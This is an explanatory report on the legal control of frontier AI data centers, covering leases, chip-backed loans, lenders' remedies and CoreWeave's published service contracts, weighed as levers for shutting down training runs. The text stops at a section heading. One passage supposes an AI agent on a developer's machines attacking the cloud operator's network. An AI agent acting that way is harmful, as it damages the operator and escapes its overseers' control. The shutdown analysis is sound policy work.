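# Who legally controls frontier data centers and cloud compute

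## What it means to control a data center

A data center is a building that houses computers and supplies them with electricity, cooling and network connections. Frontier data centers are large enough to train or serve the most capable AI models. Training a model means running a very long computation over large amounts of data, and serving it means running the finished model to answer users. Both take compute, the processing capacity of AI chips over time. Some leading AI developers own almost none of the machines they depend on. One company may own the chips, another may own the building, and a third may run the site. Lenders may hold claims on all of it, and governments can give orders to each of these parties.

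Control over a data center consists of particular legal rights: titles, leases, lenders' claims, service contracts, licenses and the powers of states. Anyone who wants to set conditions on AI development, stop a system or check what a developer trained needs a legal right to do so. American law matters most because American companies own most of the world's AI compute and have published most of the contracts about it.

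### The layers

A data center needs land, permits to build on it, and a building with halls for the machines, cooling equipment and locked doors. The land and building are of little use without electricity. *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026), a study by the research institute Epoch AI of the AI developer Anthropic's building program, covers five sites that each need between 168 and 430 megawatts for the computing equipment alone. Sites with a grid connection that large, and the permits to use it, are scarcer than empty parcels. Some developers avoid the grid and have gas-fired generators built on the site.

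The chips sit in racks inside the halls. Most come from Nvidia, but Google and Amazon also design their own, called TPUs and Trainium respectively. A network of fast links joins thousands of chips so they can work on a single training run, and fiber lines connect the site to the outside. Management software assigns jobs to machines, starts and stops those jobs, records what they used, and controls who can log in. The company that runs the site has such software, and a large customer often runs its own on top of it. *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) describes an "orchestration layer" that Anthropic uses to distribute its work across four families of chips at several cloud companies.

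The last layer is the model weights, the billions of numbers that make up a trained model. Their holder can copy them to another site, so a creditor can seize every chip in a building without seizing the model.

What a party can do depends on which layer it controls. Whoever can cut the electricity can stop every machine on a site but cannot single out one model, and may not know which models run there. Whoever controls the management software can end one job and leave the others running. The contracts also vary in length. Anthropic leases some of its chips for five years, and the initial lease on one of the buildings meant for them runs for ten. *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion* (Global Data Center Hub, 2026) reports that some of the company's power and facility agreements run for twenty. A landlord or power supplier may therefore stay in place through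 several generations of machines.

### Five kinds of control

The owner of a chip holds title to it and may sell it, lease it out or pledge it to a lender. An owner who leases out a chip usually gives up the right to use it during the lease, but may take it back when the lease ends. Possession is physical custody, which in practice means holding the keys to the hall where the machine stands. The operator runs the machine from day to day, and its staff replace parts, install software and can switch it off. The user has access to the machine under a contract and decides what it computes. Jurisdiction is a state's legal power to make and enforce rules for a place, a company or a person, and several states can have it over the same machine at once.

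Different parties can hold each of these forms of control over the same chip. In June 2026, the investment firm Apollo (2026) announced the AI XPV Platform with the chip company Broadcom and the investor Blackstone. The platform borrows money, buys racks of TPUs and leases them to Anthropic. Investors have committed $34.5 billion in debt, according to Epoch AI. Fierce Network's *Broadcom, Apollo, and Blackstone launch platform to deploy 20GW of AI infra* reports that the racks are going to sites based on Fluidstack, a cloud company. One of Fluidstack's sites for Anthropic is Lake Mariner in New York State, where project companies sponsored by the data center developer TeraWulf own the buildings. Fluidstack rents the buildings and supplies Anthropic with space and operating services.

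Suppose one of the leased racks is at Lake Mariner. AI XPV Platform owns the rack, and a TeraWulf company owns the building. Fluidstack has custody of the rack and runs it, Anthropic decides what it computes, and the governments of New York and the United States have jurisdiction. Some lenders have a claim on the rack, and others have a claim on the building. If Anthropic stops paying, Broadcom can take over the lease of the chips or arrange their sale. If Fluidstack stops paying, Google can take over the lease of the building.

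Each of these rights is narrower than the word "control" suggests. Owning the rack does not give a company the right to enter the hall, and the building's owner does not get a password to the machines by virtue of owning the building. Anthropic can use the whole rack for its own work but cannot sell the rack, and a government needs a statute or a court order before it can compel any of the other parties to act. Many real sites are more complicated than this example. A company may own its chips, put them in a rented hall and hire a contractor to maintain them.

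### Who owns the compute

Epoch AI, which has the best public figures, estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of the world's AI compute in the last quarter of 2025, up from 63% in the first quarter of 2024. These companies are often called hyperscalers because of the size of their data center fleets. Google had about a quarter of the world total and Meta about a tenth.

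These are estimates, since few companies publish how many chips they have. Epoch AI's *Methodology* describes how Epoch infers the total number of chips sold, mostly from the sellers' revenue, and then divides them among buyers. Nvidia has disclosed that its largest cloud and hyperscale customers account for around half of its data center revenue. Financial analysts have estimated each company's share of that half, and Epoch checks their estimates against each company's capital spending. It assigns all TPUs to Google and all Trainium chips to Amazon. To add up different chips, Epoch converts them to Nvidia H100-equivalents based on how many low-precision arithmetic operations each can perform per second. A recent TPU counts as about 2.3 H100-equivalents. The unit is rough because actual performance depends on the task.

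Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners explorer* also uses "owner" loosely, without a strict legal test. It counts rented compute toward the cloud company that provides it, and it may credit a technology company with chips that outside investors partly own or that lenders hold as collateral. The 71% figure is therefore probably a little high as a measure of legal title, but it may understate hyperscalers' commercial reach because they also rent capacity. Microsoft, for example, rents from smaller AI cloud companies and provides that capacity to its own customers. Arrangements like AI XPV Platform will make the count harder because they place TPUs with an investors' company instead of Google. The data also don't show which country the chips are in, which is what a government would most want to know.

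### Who uses it

Ownership figures leave out developers that rent computing power. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (September 2026) partly fills this gap. It estimates how much compute five leading American developers used for research, training and serving their models at the end of 2025.

| Developer | Compute used, December 2025 (H100-equivalents) | 90% interval | Main source |
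|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000–2,185,000 | Rented from Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000–2,549,000 | Parent company |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000–1,717,000 | Rented from Amazon and Google |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 606,000–1,638,000 | Parent company |
| SpaceXAI | 615,000 | 551,000–700,000 | Parent company |

The quality of the evidence varies from row to row. OpenAI disclosed that its data centers had 1.9 gigawatts of capacity at the end of 2025, enough to power about 1.5 million American homes. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) converts this capacity into a number of chips by assuming that OpenAI's purchases of capacity followed Nvidia's sales in each year. A separate calculation from OpenAI's reported cloud spending gave 1.64 million H100-equivalents, close to the first estimate. The figure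 for Anthropic rests on a leaked memo in which OpenAI, a competitor, put Anthropic's capacity at 1.4 gigawatts. That is about three-quarters of OpenAI's capacity, yet Anthropic reportedly spent only 42% as much on cloud computing that year. Cheaper chips, or growth late in the year, could explain the difference.

It is hard to separate the computing power used by Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, from the rest of the company's. Epoch estimates that Google had about 3.4 million H100-equivalents running at the end of 2025. Google has said that around half of its machine-learning compute serves its cloud business. Epoch's central guess is that DeepMind's models and research account for 35% of the cloud half and 57% of the rest, which gives DeepMind 46% of the total, or 1.58 million H100-equivalents. Epoch admits that the two percentages are largely guesswork, as is its split of Meta's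 compute between the company's AI laboratory and the systems that choose advertisements and posts.

Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (May 2026) estimates that OpenAI used 10% to 15% of the world's AI compute in operation at the end of 2025. The range is wide partly because nobody outside the industry knows how long chips wait between sale and installation. If the delay was three months, about 16 million H100-equivalents were running worldwide, but if it was six months, only about 12 million were. The five September estimates add up to about 6.1 million, so these developers together used 38% of the larger total or about half of the smaller one. The rest went to other developers, openly available models, and uses such as recommending videos, and a rule that applied only to the five developers would not cover it.

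All of this describes the industry as it was almost a year ago, and it has grown quickly since. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* for October and November 2026 report that the computing power of newly sold chips doubles about every nine months, and that spending on compute grows about fourfold a year at Anthropic and threefold at OpenAI. Both developers have probably increased their share of the total.

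### Parents and landlords

DeepMind gets its compute from its parent company, Google, so it has no lease that a supplier could end. Google's management decides how much compute goes to DeepMind and how much to paying customers, including Anthropic. An outsider who wants to influence what DeepMind trains has to deal with Google, which owns, operates and uses the chips.

OpenAI and Anthropic hold their compute through contracts with other companies. Global Data Center Hub, citing Anthropic's prospectus, notes that the company spent $482 million on property and equipment in the first half of 2026. By the end of June, Anthropic had also signed leases worth about $321.4 billion that had not yet begun. By November an amended prospectus listed $900.9 billion in purchase and lease obligations, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026). Anthropic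 warned investors that its suppliers, which are also its competitors, might "prioritize their own compute needs" and "gain insight" into its business.

Under a program called Anthropic Direct, partners obtain the land, power and buildings and manage the sites, and Anthropic leases the compute. Forlini describes this as Anthropic essentially setting up its own data centers, which overstates its legal rights. Anthropic will also lease data centers from Theseus Infrastructure, a venture that Macquarie (2026) announced in August. Theseus will develop and operate the data centers, and it will be owned by funds managed by Macquarie together with GIC, Singapore's sovereign wealth fund. These arrangements make Anthropic less dependent on its competitors, but it still leases from other companies.

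Some compute runs a developer's models but is not the developer's in any sense. Microsoft sells access to OpenAI's models from its own machines, which in 2025 may have equaled as much as a quarter of OpenAI's own fleet. Epoch AI points out that a developer may lack operational control over such machines and be unable to move them to research. An order addressed to OpenAI alone might therefore leave copies of its models running elsewhere.

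### What control could be for

Debates about AI policy often involve three purposes for controlling data centers: compute governance, shutdown authority and verification. Compute governance means steering AI development through rules on access to chips and data centers, such as requiring licenses to export chips or requiring cloud companies to check who their customers are. Shutdown authority is the legal power to order that a model, a training run or a whole facility stop. Closing a facility also cuts off every unrelated customer in it, while stopping a model requires reaching each place that holds its weights. Verification means establishing, from evidence other than the developer's word, when a training run took place, which chips it used, and how much computation it required, usually measured in arithmetic operations (FLOP).

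A right that serves one of these purposes may be useless for another. A licensing system can work slowly and still shape who gets to build what, but a shutdown order that takes effect after three months is little help in an emergency. An inspector needs records but doesn't need the power to shut down compute. A legal lever is a right or power to condition, stop or inspect the use of compute. Assessing one requires knowing who holds it, what triggers it, how fast it works, which compute it covers, and what its holder can know.

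Anthropic's contract with SpaceX, which owns the Colossus data centers in Memphis, is an example of control that both parties hold. Anthropic agreed in May 2026 to pay $1.25 billion a month until May 2029, and either party may end the agreements on 90 days' notice, according to a passage from SpaceX's prospectus reproduced by the programmer Willison (2026). Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Pay SpaceX Nearly $45 Billion for Computing Deal* (2026) also drew attention to the termination clause. Either company can decide to give notice without the agreement of a regulator or court. Three months' notice is short for a three-year contract but far too long to interrupt a training run that someone believes to be dangerous.

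SpaceX's right to take back its machines by giving notice affects a considerable part of Anthropic's compute. Three months' fees come to $3.75 billion, more than a third of what Anthropic spent on all its compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026. But Anthropic could keep working on machines from Amazon, Google and others, and its orchestration software is partly designed for this. The right to give notice also gives SpaceX no knowledge of what Anthropic trains on its machines, so SpaceX could take them back without ever finding out.

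## Property rights: landlords, tenants and lenders

SpaceX owns both the Memphis data centers and the chips that Anthropic rents there. At many other large sites, several companies divide the property rights. The campus that OpenAI uses in Abilene, Texas, has a landowner, a joint venture that owns the buildings, a group of lenders, and a tenant that owns the chips.

### The Abilene chain

Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene* estimates that the campus had about 1.02 million H100-equivalents in November 2026, in eight buildings with 824 megawatts of power for computing equipment. That is more than half of what OpenAI used across all its sites at the end of 2025.

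Lancium, a data center developer, owns the land and provides the site's power infrastructure. According to the property news outlet Bisnow, another developer, Crusoe, holds the 900-acre site under a ground lease, a long lease of land on which the tenant puts up its own buildings. Crusoe began as a cryptocurrency miner, and its leaders admitted they had never built anything close to this size.

A joint venture owns the buildings. Crusoe (2024) announced that real estate funds managed by the investment firm Blue Owl would sponsor the first two buildings with the investor Primary Digital Infrastructure, and that Crusoe would design, build and operate them. In *Kirkland Advises Blue Owl Funds on JV and Financing* (2025), the funds' law firm, Kirkland & Ellis, reported a $3.4 billion venture and a $2.3 billion construction loan arranged by JPMorgan. JPMorgan led a second loan of $7.1 billion for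 the other six buildings, according to CommercialSearch's *Blue Owl JV Lands $7.1B for Data Center Project*. The Financial Times, quoted in Siegler's *The Stargate Data Center Layer Cake*, gave a slightly higher total of $9.6 billion for the two loans and reported that Crusoe and Blue Owl had put in about $5 billion in cash.

Oracle is the tenant of the Abilene buildings, and OpenAI is Oracle's customer. PFI's *DC deals go short* (2026) names both companies as tenants, but the companies' own statements point to Oracle alone. Crusoe said in 2024 that a "Fortune 100 hyperscale tenant" had leased the whole first phase, which fits Oracle but not OpenAI, whose revenue was far too small. Shih's *Crusoe brings online hyperscale data centre in Abilene, TX* (2025) reports that Crusoe confirmed Oracle's cloud business as the anchor tenant when the first phase opened. In September 2026, Oracle's Clay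 Magouyrk told investors that six of the eight buildings had been "delivered to the customer".

Oracle's lease runs for 15 years. The Financial Times reported in 2025 that Oracle would also buy about 400,000 of Nvidia's GB200 chips for the site, for about $40 billion, and lease the computing power to OpenAI. Siegler calls this a sublease, but a customer for computing power gets only the access that its service contract grants, whereas a subtenant takes possession of the premises.

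The chips could have gone to a different user. Elon Musk's xAI walked away from a deal with Oracle to use the site before OpenAI came in. In March 2026, Oracle and OpenAI dropped a planned expansion of the campus after long talks over financing and OpenAI's changing needs. Meta then considered leasing the expansion site from Crusoe, according to Bloomberg's *Oracle and OpenAI End Plans to Expand Flagship Data Center* (2026). A landlord can turn down a prospective tenant for almost any reason, including doubts about what the tenant plans to train, but after signing a lease it has only the rights that the lease and the law give it.

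### Why lenders preferred Oracle

The owner of a leased data center repays its loans from the rent. If the tenant fails, the lenders are left with a claim on a specialized building, so they look closely at the tenant's credit. OpenAI spent much of 2025 trying to build its own data centers and found that it would have to pay a large premium to borrow. Lenders offered much better terms when a stronger company such as Oracle signed the lease, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI couldn’t finance its data centers*, which summarizes reporting by The Information. OpenAI had large losses and depended on investors for cash, while Oracle had an established, profitable business.

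In August 2026, OpenAI itself signed a 20-year lease on a planned 10-gigawatt campus in Ohio with SB Energy, a company backed by the Japanese investor SoftBank. Kanchwala reports in *OpenAI Signs 20-Year 10-Gigawatt Ohio Data Center Lease Backed By Nvidia* that Nvidia will support the financing of the first five gigawatts and become the exclusive chip supplier for that part. Nvidia's support serves some of the same purpose as Oracle's signature in Abilene.

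Oracle's credit has limits too. By November 2026, investors had spent weeks asking how the company would pay for its OpenAI contract. After raising a final $20 billion, half in stock and half in debt, Oracle said the contract was fully funded (Faisal, 2026, *Oracle Says Its OpenAI Infrastructure Deal Is Fully Funded*). The funding includes credit from suppliers (vendor financing).

### What became of Stargate

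The Stargate joint venture did not invest in the Abilene data center, although people often call Abilene the first Stargate site. OpenAI, SoftBank and Oracle announced the venture at the White House in January 2025, with the Abu Dhabi investor MGX as another backer, and promised to spend $500 billion on AI infrastructure. Kirkland & Ellis' press release on Abilene wrongly describes Stargate as a federal government initiative. Stargate's backers were private investors, and the government was not a partner.

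More than a year later, the venture had hired no staff and was not actively developing any data centers, according to The Decoder's *Stargate's $500 billion AI infrastructure project reportedly stalls over unresolved disputes*. The partners could not agree on who would control the sites. OpenAI and SoftBank reached a compromise in January 2026 on a site in Milam County, Texas. Each invested $500 million in SB Energy, which will build and own the campus. OpenAI's role doesn't make it the owner, but it has a great deal of influence over the hardware because it decides how to group the chips and how to design the racks, cooling and power systems.

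The Financial Times reported that by April 2026 OpenAI had in practice abandoned the Stargate joint venture for separate deals with Oracle and others. OpenAI now calls Stargate an "umbrella for our compute strategy", as quoted in Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI has effectively abandoned first-party Stargate data centers*. At a Stargate site in Narvik, Norway, Microsoft took over the lease and will rent capacity to OpenAI. A regulator who wanted to put conditions on Stargate would have to deal with a different set of owners and tenants at each site.

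### Meta's Hyperion

Meta has used outside money in Louisiana while keeping more control. In October 2025 it announced a joint venture with Blue Owl funds to own Hyperion, a data center campus in Richland Parish. The funds hold 80% of the venture and Meta holds 20%. The partners expected the buildings and the long-lived power, cooling and network equipment to cost about $27 billion. Meta manages the construction and the property, and rents the finished campus from the venture.

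Meta's leases have an initial term of four years, with options to extend. Investors would not normally finance a campus this expensive on such a short lease, so Meta gave them a guarantee for the first 16 years of operation. If Meta leaves and the campus has lost too much value, Meta must cover part of the loss, up to a cap.

In Abilene, the company that uses the machines is separate from the tenant, the building's owners and the landowner. At Hyperion, Meta is the user, tenant, property manager and part owner. Blue Owl's funds own most of the venture, but they need Meta's rent, and Meta can leave after four years. That makes it hard for the funds to impose conditions on what Meta trains.

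### What a lease gives each side

A commercial lease gives the tenant exclusive possession, the right to keep others out of the premises, including the landlord. The landlord owes the tenant "quiet enjoyment", a promise not to interfere with the tenant's use of the property. Courts in most American states read this promise into a lease even if it is unwritten. A landlord who cut off electricity to a paying tenant's machines would usually break this promise, and the tenant could claim damages and ask a court to order the landlord to restore power.

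Leases typically let the landlord enter the building to inspect or repair it after giving notice, and without notice in an emergency such as a fire. Because these clauses exist to protect people and property, a landlord who relied on one out of fear of the model being trained inside would have trouble persuading a court that the entry was allowed, unless the lease defined an emergency to include that danger.

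Leases also commonly require the tenant to obey the laws that apply to its use of the premises. If a statute limited training runs, a tenant that broke the limit could face government enforcement and also be in default under its lease. Without such a statute, the landlord could not use this clause to limit training runs.

When a tenant defaults, the landlord normally has to give notice and allow time to fix the problem. After that it can seek rent and damages, or end the lease and go to court to evict the tenant. Texas is fairly friendly to landlords. Its Property Code lets a commercial landlord change the locks if the tenant is behind on rent, but in most other cases the landlord needs a court order to keep a tenant out. A lease can change these rules, and a tenant as large as Oracle has the bargaining power to insist on better terms.

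Disputes between landlords and tenants tend to concern money and delays. In September 2026, Oracle sent the developer of a New Mexico data center a force majeure notice because of energy delays, according to *Oracle issues 'force majeure' notice to developer of New Mexico data center* (Wheatley, 2026). A force majeure clause covers events outside a party's control that prevent it from performing a contract.

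### Borrowing against chips

The Abilene lenders financed buildings, but lenders also finance chips. CoreWeave, a cloud company that supplies OpenAI and Meta, has filed several of its loan agreements with the US Securities and Exchange Commission. CoreWeave's *Credit Agreement* (2026), signed in May, covers a loan of up to $3.1 billion. The borrower is a subsidiary that CoreWeave set up for this purpose. It holds the chips and the customer contracts, and it must keep its money and records separate from the rest of the company.

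The lenders have a security interest in nearly everything the subsidiary owns, which means they have a claim on that property that they can enforce if the borrower defaults. The collateral includes the servers, the bank accounts that receive customers' payments, and the shares in the subsidiary itself. It also includes the customer contracts and any data center leases that CoreWeave has transferred to the subsidiary. The agreement expressly prevents the parties from excluding these contracts.

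CoreWeave removed the customers' names from that agreement but named OpenAI in an amendment to an earlier one. CoreWeave's *First Amendment to Credit Agreement and Parent Guarantee and Pledge Agreement* (2026) shows that it transferred part of a March 2025 contract with OpenAI to a borrowing subsidiary. The subsidiary's loan, which CoreWeave (2025) put at $2.6 billion, pays for equipment to serve OpenAI. The subsidiary must keep its billings and receipts from the contract at or above 85% of the projected amount, measured over three months, although its owner can cover a shortfall with new money.

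Lenders care about the customer contract because chips lose value quickly, and a reliable customer's payments can repay the loan before that happens. In March 2026, CoreWeave borrowed $8.5 billion against chips and a customer contract. Kirkland & Ellis' *Kirkland Advises CoreWeave on Landmark $8.5B Financing Facility* (2026) describes this as the first such loan to get an investment-grade rating. Bloomberg's *CoreWeave Raises $8.5 Billion GPU Loan Backed by Meta Deal* (2026) reports that the customer was Meta, with contracts worth at least $19 billion. In August, CoreWeave announced another loan, which was made against shorter contracts and rated below investment grade. That loan lets CoreWeave rent the chips to someone else when the first contracts end, so its lenders depend less on one customer.

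The many events that count as default under CoreWeave's May 2026 agreement include bankruptcy, a change in who owns the borrower, and failure to pay court judgments of more than $40 million. The borrower's net operating income must also be at least 1.35 times its debt payments over a three-month period. The borrower's owner can fix a shortfall by putting in more money, and the lenders cannot seize the collateral because of the shortfall while the owner still has time to fix it.

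Under CoreWeave's loan, if a customer contract or data center lease is suspended or blocked by a court, the borrower defaults unless it replaces the agreement with a similar one within 90 days. A government order against a customer could therefore put the loan at risk. An order that stopped only a training run might not, because the contract could stay in force and the customer could keep paying.

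The loan also makes it harder for CoreWeave to stop serving a customer voluntarily. The borrower needs its lenders' consent to suspend or cancel a customer contract if doing so would seriously harm its finances. If CoreWeave became worried about a training run, it might need consent from a group of banks before suspending the customer, even if the service contract allowed the suspension.

The lenders receive the serial numbers of the server racks within 60 days of each borrowing, monthly reports on construction and installation, and quarterly operating reports. Their representatives may visit the properties and look at the financial records. These rights could help someone establish which machines were in a building at a given time, but they don't include access to the customer's code or records of its training runs.

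### Disabling chips after a default

The Uniform Commercial Code is a model law on commercial transactions that American states have adopted with some variations. Section 9-609 sets out what a secured lender can do with collateral after a default. In New York's version, published by the State Senate as *Secured Party's Right to Take Possession after Default*, the lender may take the collateral away, or may leave equipment where it is, make it unusable, and sell it from the debtor's premises.

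The second option was written with heavy machinery in mind, because removing and storing it can be impractical or too expensive, according to the official comments reproduced in Maine Legislature's *An Act to Adopt the Model Revised Article 9 Secured Transactions*. A hall full of AI servers presents the same problem. The statute does not specify how a lender should disable equipment, so switching off the power and locking the borrower out of the management software might both qualify.

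This is the closest thing in ordinary property law to a private right to shut down a cluster, and it has several limits:

- The borrower must be in default. The comments say that this condition is explicit in the current version of the law, and that the section does not excuse unreasonable conduct.
- Without a court order, the lender must act without a "breach of the peace". The code does not define this phrase. Business Law Today's *Remedies Outside the Box* warns that a lender who gets it wrong may be liable for trespass or for wrongfully taking property. Forcing a way past a data center's guards would be a serious risk.
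- A lender with a higher-ranking claim has the better right to possession.
- The borrower can get the collateral back by paying what it owes, so the lender can't keep the machines off permanently for safety reasons.

The section allows a lender to disable equipment on "a debtor's premises", but CoreWeave's chips are often in buildings that belong to someone else. CoreWeave's May 2026 agreement therefore requires the borrower to make its best efforts to get access agreements from the owners of those buildings within 120 days. If an owner refuses, the lenders may need a court order to reach their collateral.

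The section is also limited to equipment and other personal property. Mortgage law governs loans against land and buildings, so a bank with a mortgage on the Abilene buildings would not get a right under the section to disable Oracle's chips.

### Can the owner stop a training run?

The owner of the building or the chips can stop a training run only if it has a legal right to end the use of the machines, can exercise that right when the danger appears, and has a way to reach the machines. Stopping those machines must also be enough to stop the run.

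The first condition usually fails because nobody is in default. A developer can pay on time, comply with its contracts and still train a dangerous model. The table shows what each party in Abilene would probably need before it could lawfully stop the machines. The contracts are private, so we assume ordinary terms.

| Party | What it holds | What it would need |
|---|---|---|
| Lancium | The land | A default under the ground lease that nobody fixes |
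| Crusoe, Blue Owl funds and Primary | The buildings | A default by Oracle, and probably a court order |
| JPMorgan and other lenders | A claim on the buildings | A default by the owners, and then a default by Oracle |
| Oracle | The lease and the chips | A right to suspend service under its contract with OpenAI |
| OpenAI | The use of the chips | Only its own decision |

The lenders need two defaults because foreclosing on a building does not usually remove a tenant who is paying rent. Large tenants generally insist on an agreement that lets them stay if the landlord's lenders foreclose. JPMorgan and the other lenders would then become the landlord, with a landlord's limited rights.

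Even after a default, bankruptcy can stop an owner or lender from acting. An automatic stay takes effect as soon as a company files for bankruptcy in the United States. Creditors then can't seize or disable the company's property without the court's permission, and a landlord generally can't evict it. The company can keep operating while it reorganizes. It normally has 120 days to decide whether to keep a commercial lease, and the court can add 90 more. A clause that ends the lease merely because the tenant filed for bankruptcy is usually unenforceable.

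CoreWeave's lenders require its borrowing subsidiary to have an independent manager or director, which makes it less likely that the parent company will pull the subsidiary into its own bankruptcy. If the subsidiary does file, its lenders can ask the court to lift the stay that blocks them from seizing its assets, for example because the chips are losing value and nothing protects the lenders from the loss. Under the loan agreement, the banks acting for the lenders need not do anything that might violate the stay. The stay generally does not prevent government agencies from enforcing health, safety and other regulatory laws.

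Physical control is separate from legal control. Crusoe operates the Abilene buildings, and its staff could presumably cut the power in minutes. If they did so without a legal right, Crusoe could owe enormous damages, and a court might order it to restore the power within days. The machines would still have stopped in the meantime. In an emergency, this ability could matter more than anything in the lease, but it is a poor basis for policy because it depends on a company being willing to break its contracts.

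Stopping the machines might only delay the run. Developers regularly save copies of a model during training to recover from hardware failures. With a recent copy and enough chips elsewhere, OpenAI could resume training. Few sites are as large as Abilene, though, so finding replacement capacity might take months.

### Could leases and loans include safety conditions?

Landlords and lenders could ask for safety conditions when negotiating contracts. A lease might forbid the tenant to train models above a certain size, or to let customers train them, unless an independent auditor has confirmed that the developer is following its published safety policy. In Abilene, Oracle leases from a joint venture, so it would have to include the same condition in its contract with OpenAI. Otherwise Oracle could be in default on its lease because of training it had no right to stop.

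Loan agreements already include conditions that serve public purposes. CoreWeave's agreement requires the borrower to maintain policies against corruption, money laundering and sanctions violations. Breaking this promise is a default, without the 30-day grace period that applies to many of the borrower's other promises. A safety condition could work the same way. But lenders could face penalties themselves over sanctions and corruption, so they have more reason to care about those than about a training run that harms the public without threatening repayment.

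Enforcement is the main difficulty. Under CoreWeave's agreement, the lenders decide whether to call in the loan after most kinds of default, and Morgan Stanley acts on their behalf. Morgan Stanley has no duty to inspect the borrower's properties or books, and the agreement treats it as unaware of a default until someone notifies it in writing. The lenders can also waive a condition, and they would often want to, because enforcing it would mean stopping the customer whose payments cover the loan.

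A contract could instead give an outsider, such as a public agency or a safety institute, its own right to sue. The outsider would also need access to evidence about the training run, and the contract would have to prevent the parties from removing the condition without the outsider's consent. Borrowers would resist this, and lenders would probably charge more for a loan that a third party could disrupt. A government could require such a clause in return for something the company wants, such as lower property taxes. Local authorities often reduce a company's property taxes by taking legal title to its equipment and leasing it back, and the lease could include conditions. CoreWeave's agreement allows for tax arrangements in which the other party holds legal title to the chips.

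Lenders could most easily enforce safety conditions before they pay out the money. CoreWeave's lenders paid out the $3.1 billion in installments. For each one, the borrower had to show that it was not in default and that the halls where the chips would go had power. The lenders could also have required proof of a safety audit and refused to pay without it. Lenders can refuse payment without entering a building or asking a court for permission, but this affects only chips that the borrower has yet to pay for.

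## Cloud contracts: what the operator may see, refuse and switch off

Oracle's power to interrupt OpenAI's work in Abilene depends on a service contract that the two companies have kept private, as is usual for such contracts. When Anthropic agreed in April 2026 to rent capacity from CoreWeave for several years, the companies declined to give precise financial terms, according to Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Will Use CoreWeave’s AI Capacity to Power Claude* (2026). But CoreWeave has filed its OpenAI and Meta agreements with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), and they show how much power an operator may give up to win a large customer.

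### Two published contracts

A master services agreement sets the general terms under which a customer places orders. CoreWeave's *Master Services Agreement* with OpenAI, dated May 2025, covers a bare-metal service, in which OpenAI gets whole machines and runs its own software on them. CoreWeave's *Master Services Agreement* with Meta, dated December 2023, also covers services in which CoreWeave manages more of the software. Meta was still using that agreement in September 2025, when it ordered up to $14.2 billion of computing under it.

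| Issue | OpenAI agreement | Meta agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Customer violates the acceptable use policy | CoreWeave can claim compensation but cannot terminate | A breach, which can lead to termination if it is material and Meta does not fix it |
| Threat to the security of CoreWeave's network | Suspension only if OpenAI requests it | CoreWeave may suspend at its own discretion |
| Monitoring of use | Only statistics on CoreWeave's own performance | CoreWeave may monitor Meta's use and keep statistics |
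| Checking customer data for legal problems | No duty and no right | No duty |
| Service after termination | Continues for a transition period | No transition period in the published text |

CoreWeave removed important details before filing, including the caps on liability, most of the notice periods, the time each customer has to fix a breach, and the length of OpenAI's transition period. The filings give only the titles of the exhibits, so the text of the acceptable use policies is missing. Under both agreements, a separate order prevails if it conflicts with the general terms, so an unpublished order could give CoreWeave a right that the general terms deny it, or take away one that they grant.

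### Breaking the rules of use

An acceptable use policy is a cloud company's list of forbidden uses. Under Meta's agreement with CoreWeave, any use that violates the policy is a breach. CoreWeave can give notice of a material breach and terminate if Meta does not fix it in time.

OpenAI must follow CoreWeave's acceptable use policy too, but its agreement removes the usual penalty of termination. The agreement expressly denies CoreWeave the right to terminate because OpenAI violated the policy or used the service unlawfully, and it omits the policy from the list of documents whose material violation counts as a material breach. CoreWeave's only remedy is an indemnity, which requires OpenAI to pay CoreWeave's costs if a third party brings a claim over the misuse.

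The agreement does not cap this indemnity, so unlawful use could cost OpenAI a great deal. But the indemnity applies only if someone makes a claim against CoreWeave. A model still in training has usually not harmed anyone yet, so there may be nobody to bring a claim.

### When CoreWeave may suspend service

Suspension is faster than termination and usually temporary. Meta's agreement lets CoreWeave suspend service "in CoreWeave's sole discretion" for emergency maintenance, to protect the security of its systems, or to comply with government orders. OpenAI's agreement starts from the opposite rule. CoreWeave may not suspend service for any reason that the agreement doesn't list, and the list is short:

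- a law enforcement order, subpoena or injunction that expressly requires CoreWeave to suspend
- a legally binding demand from a regulator with authority over CoreWeave or its affiliates
- planned outages that both companies have agreed to
- force majeure
- unpaid bills that OpenAI does not dispute in good faith, after notice and time to pay
- a request from OpenAI under the security standards

If an AI agent on OpenAI's machines attacked CoreWeave's network, terms like Meta's would let CoreWeave cut the agent off at once. Under OpenAI's terms, CoreWeave would have to get a court order, ask OpenAI to request a suspension, or argue that the attack was force majeure. A court might well forgive CoreWeave for defending its own network, but CoreWeave's lawyers would have to judge that during the attack.

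Under this wording, a court order requiring OpenAI to stop a training run would not by itself let CoreWeave suspend service, because it would not expressly require CoreWeave to do anything. An agency that regulates AI developers but has no authority over cloud companies could not rely on the regulator clause either, and would need an injunction that names CoreWeave. A government that wants the operator to help with a shutdown should therefore address its order to the operator as well as the developer.

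When CoreWeave suspends service because of an order, it must tell OpenAI immediately unless the law forbids it. It must also help OpenAI challenge a court or law enforcement order if OpenAI wants to, and use its best efforts to restore service. OpenAI stops paying for the suspended service unless its own breach was the sole cause, so CoreWeave could lose revenue by obeying an order.

### Ending the contract

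Under both agreements, CoreWeave can terminate if the customer becomes insolvent or fails to fix a material breach. If Meta repeatedly fails to pay, CoreWeave can terminate without giving it another chance. Nothing in the published text of either agreement lets CoreWeave terminate simply because it no longer wants the customer.

After termination, CoreWeave must keep providing the service to OpenAI for a transition period and give at least two weeks' notice of when that period will end. This applies even if CoreWeave terminated because OpenAI didn't pay, though on conditions that CoreWeave has redacted. The transition gives OpenAI time to move its work, which is sensible in a commercial dispute, but it also means CoreWeave can't stop a dangerous training run quickly by terminating the contract.

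### What CoreWeave may see

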